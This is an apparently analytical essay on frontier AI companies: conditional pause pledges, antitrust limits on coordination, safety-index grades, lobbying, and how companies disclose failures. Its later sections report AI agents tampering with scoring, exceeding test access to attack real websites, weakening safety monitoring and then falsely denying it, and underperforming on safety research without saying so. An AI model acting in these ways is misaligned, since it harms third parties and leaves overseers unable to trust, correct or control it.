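By 2026 the companies were publicly asking for a joint solution. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules, not "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

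The chief executives' views on how fast to develop AI grew closer over the summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September call for slower progress, Karpf reported.

These are conditional commitments, promises to be careful only if rivals are careful too. They are easy to make, since the condition may never be met, but they can still be sincere. A company that believes its pause would only let someone worse take the lead should want this kind of promise, because the measure in the fourth row of the table starts to work once the rival adopts it too.

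Amodei's latest proposal is a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If safety requires the longer period, competition is currently shortening Anthropic's wait by roughly 46 days or more per model. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

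### Why willing companies still need proof

An agreement could make even selfish companies careful. Suppose two companies are each worth $1.5 trillion and a disaster caused by either would destroy both. Each can buy the $2 billion measure, which cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If only one buys it, that company loses $10 billion of value to the other. The table shows what one company gains or loses compared with neither company buying the measure, ignoring everyone else's losses.

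| | The rival buys the measure | The rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The company buys it** | Gains $1 billion | Loses $10.5 billion |
| **The company doesn't** | Gains $11.5 billion | No change |

Even two selfish companies are both better off if both buy the measure than if neither does. But each is $10.5 billion better off skipping it, whatever its rival does. An agreement to buy it will hold only if each company expects breaking it to cost more than that. If inspectors had a 25% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to exceed $42 billion.

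Fast detection can replace much of the penalty. If inspectors notice the violation within the first tenth of the delay and the honest company resumes work at once, only about $1 billion shifts to the cheating company, which is no more than the agreement was worth.

Anthropic has said that a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they use so many chips and so much electricity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators with the same access as employees could help. The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei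 welcomes, but it wouldn't let either country inspect the other's training runs.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law might bar American companies from making such an agreement even if they could verify it. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they usually rule a deal to limit output illegal without considering its purpose. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause closely resembles such a deal, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

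A safety justification might not protect AI companies from an antitrust suit. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices led to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were never their customers. But they would risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

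The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead compares several versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing obliges any company to pause. A formal contract between the companies carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, fall in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

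Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down together could also spend less on research and face less pressure to cut prices. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one for safety, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

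Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the pause itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's proposed legislation would move in that direction by limiting how fast AI can improve itself and regulating the pace of frontier AI development. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals, but a pause that also covered Chinese developers would need an agreement between governments.

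## Whether companies with a safety mission behave differently

Without a law or agreement that binds all AI companies, each one decides for itself how cautious it can be. If a safety mission affects that decision, Anthropic should behave differently from rivals that sell to the same customers but whose founders and staff worry less about AI's risks.

It is hard to test fairly whether a safety mission changes how a company behaves. Only about nine companies are close enough to the frontier to compare, so one unusual leader can change the result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had founders who feared AI, so neither shows how a company without a safety mission would behave. Companies also copy one another, and when OpenAI adopts a precaution because Anthropic did, the two differ less even though Anthropic's mission had an effect. Outsiders judge companies mostly by what they publish, which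 favors those with enough staff to write long reports.

### Grades from outside experts

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree it can be controlled. For the July edition, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside researchers graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

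| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

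Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, scored between 0.47 and 0.88.

Anthropic came first, as it had in the previous edition, but its lead over OpenAI is only about as large as the difference between a C+ and a B-. The lead is largest in governance, where one of the four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's grade therefore partly reflects its having a mission, regardless of what the mission achieves.

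Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for existential safety, the grade where a safety mission should matter most. This grade covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

xAI is an awkward case for anyone who expects a founder's worries to decide how a company behaves. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but the reviewers found no evidence that his company has a meaningful safety team, and it scored about half as much as Meta. Mistral, the French company whose leaders are the most dismissive of the risk, came last. Money doesn't explain the ranking either, because Meta and Alibaba could afford far more safety work than they do.

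The institute's own views affect the grades a little. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. A bigger problem is that it can't observe what companies do internally. It acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor safety practices from good ones kept private, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

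### Promises to governments

Another approach is to check whether companies keep promises they all made. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

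OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The average was 16. By this measure, Anthropic's safety mission gave it no advantage over OpenAI, and Microsoft did almost as well without a safety mission. A gap of one or two points means little, since the two researchers who scored each answer at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Four of the questions were about labeling AI-made sound and images, and Anthropic got all four points although it made no models that produce either.

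The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last with 4 of the 30. Being at the frontier therefore seems to matter more than wealth, perhaps because officials and journalists ask frontier developers more questions.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that 11 of them, including Meta, did so. Anthropic was the only company to mention a program against theft by insiders. But a company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to tell the public how.

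At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Mistral and Z.ai signed, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework by June 2026. Companies that have one don't always publish safety reports on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic has usually published its reports on the day of release. Google has many more people to write reports than Anthropic, so the difference probably comes from priorities.

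Counting safety researchers would be a more direct test, but companies don't publish comparable figures and disagree about which jobs count as safety work. Papers are easier to count. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. This count gives minor and major papers the same weight and omits research that companies don't publish. Still, research is one of the few things that separated the three leaders from the other companies in the institute's existential safety grades.

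### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves depend less on paperwork. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating every variant five times.

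| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking between OpenAI and Anthropic is uncertain because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Both companies' lead over xAI is much too large to be due to chance.

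But the differences within companies are as striking as those between them. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and its mission can't have changed enough between the two models to explain the drop.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested for cheating, in hacking exercises with earlier models, and found the opposite ranking. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With 475 runs per model, most of that gap could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported the institute's conclusion that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its model, not just on how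 capable the model is. A company that wants to reduce cheating can therefore do so through training.

It has commercial reasons to want to, because businesses pay for reliability. Skill matters too, since a model that can finish a task honestly is less likely to take a shortcut, and a very capable model may recognize a test and behave better during it. The same companies don't always do best on Gray Swan's other tests, as they should if concern for others explained the results. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that attackers plant in web pages or documents.

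Refusing to help with chemical weapons is closer to a pure safety measure, because it does nothing for ordinary customers. Single attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

OpenAI's first place also calls for some caution because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it sells private tests to AI developers.

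### Admitting failures

A company that cares about the people it endangers should tell them when something goes wrong, even if nobody would otherwise find out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a lot of bad news about their models, though not always promptly.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. On July 30 Anthropic said its models had gained access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test was connected to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified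 everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The mistaken connection didn't fully excuse the models' behavior. In its later assessment, Anthropic described editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack. Anthropic published that transcript so others could study it.

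On October 9 Anthropic said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that it had suspended live internet access for its internal tests. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior, by Fortune's count. On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

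OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to tell some of the people their models affected. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A late report can mean that a company hadn't noticed the problem or that it kept quiet. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI seems to have known this for many months before it told the public.

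OpenAI published its most revealing report on November 4. It had given GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the others, without disclosing that its safety work was worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company couldn't find the exact cause. The report is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes tells the truth even when it is against the company's interests, because outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem and the finding was embarrassing for a company that hopes to use AI for safety research.

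Anthropic's motives for disclosure are harder to judge. Its October report came 17 days before it filed its prospectus, when hiding a serious problem from investors would have been legally risky. Neither company's record shows that it is more honest than the other. Both differ more clearly from companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey after answering every earlier edition.

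### Lobbying for rules that bind everyone

AI companies often say they would be more careful if their rivals were. Their lobbying is a test of this claim, because a company that would be more careful if not for competition should want a safety law that applies to every company.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose the safety measure costs $10 billion, and delay again shifts another $10 billion of value to a rival. A $1.5 trillion company that acts alone buys the measure if

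20 < 1.5 + 28.5α

which takes an α of about 65%. If a law makes both companies buy it, no value shifts, and each also benefits from the other's precaution. The company gains $3 billion from the two measures, and everyone else gains $37 billion minus the rival's $10 billion cost. It should support the law if

10 < 3 + 27α

which takes an α of only 26%. A company between these two values would refuse to act alone but would lobby for the law.

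Lobbying is an imperfect test of whether a company cares about safety. A company that does may still oppose a bill because it is badly written, and a self-interested company may support one because it hurts smaller competitors. Compliance costs of $10 million a year, for example, would hardly affect Anthropic but could ruin a startup.

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it. Anthropic was friendlier to the bill than most of its rivals, but it also helped to weaken it. The company first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After lawmakers accepted many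 of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, shortly before it became law. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it required little change from Anthropic, which already had a framework. OpenAI opposed even these requirements. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticized OpenAI for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. By July 2026, however, both companies had endorsed the Illinois law on safety audits.

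How much a company spends on lobbying depends largely on its size. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, while Meta spent more than $26 million. The aims of political spending differ more. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor regulation.

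Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so his donation is evidence about one leader. Anthropic's gift is better evidence about a company, even though $20 million is a small sum for it. The gift supported rules that would bind Anthropic too, and it angered people in an already hostile administration. It was probably also well timed. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations from July through September, and that groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

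Anthropic disappointed some of its allies with its proposal to Congress. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating. The bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic had called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

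The company may have thought that nothing stricter could pass, which was reasonable when Senate leaders were blocking several AI bills. But proof of imminent danger is a very high standard for a technology whose makers struggle to measure its risks. By the time the government could meet that standard, the model might already have caused harm. A company that wanted to be restrained along with its rivals would have good reason to ask for stricter rules. Amodei's later proposal for a mandatory wait before companies use a new model to build the next one is much stronger.

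### Where the companies have converged

The companies once differed more clearly on military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers criticized Anthropic in particular for a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, and that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was genuine and expensive, but the two limits it defended still allowed many other military uses.

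The same four companies have also weakened their promises to pause, which the reviewers considered the most troubling change. OpenAI has caught up with Anthropic in some areas. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tests for more dangers and uses a wider range of outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the index that publish their whistleblower policies.

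Anthropic still publishes more about how it wants its models to behave, and is the only company in the index that releases both a detailed description of the behavior it intends and the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Few customers choose a product for this, so mission is the most likely explanation, as it is for the early support for regulation. But publishing these documents takes little time or money, and the companies look much more alike when a precaution is slow or expensive. None of the nine had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had paid for or allowed a truly independent review of its safety tests.
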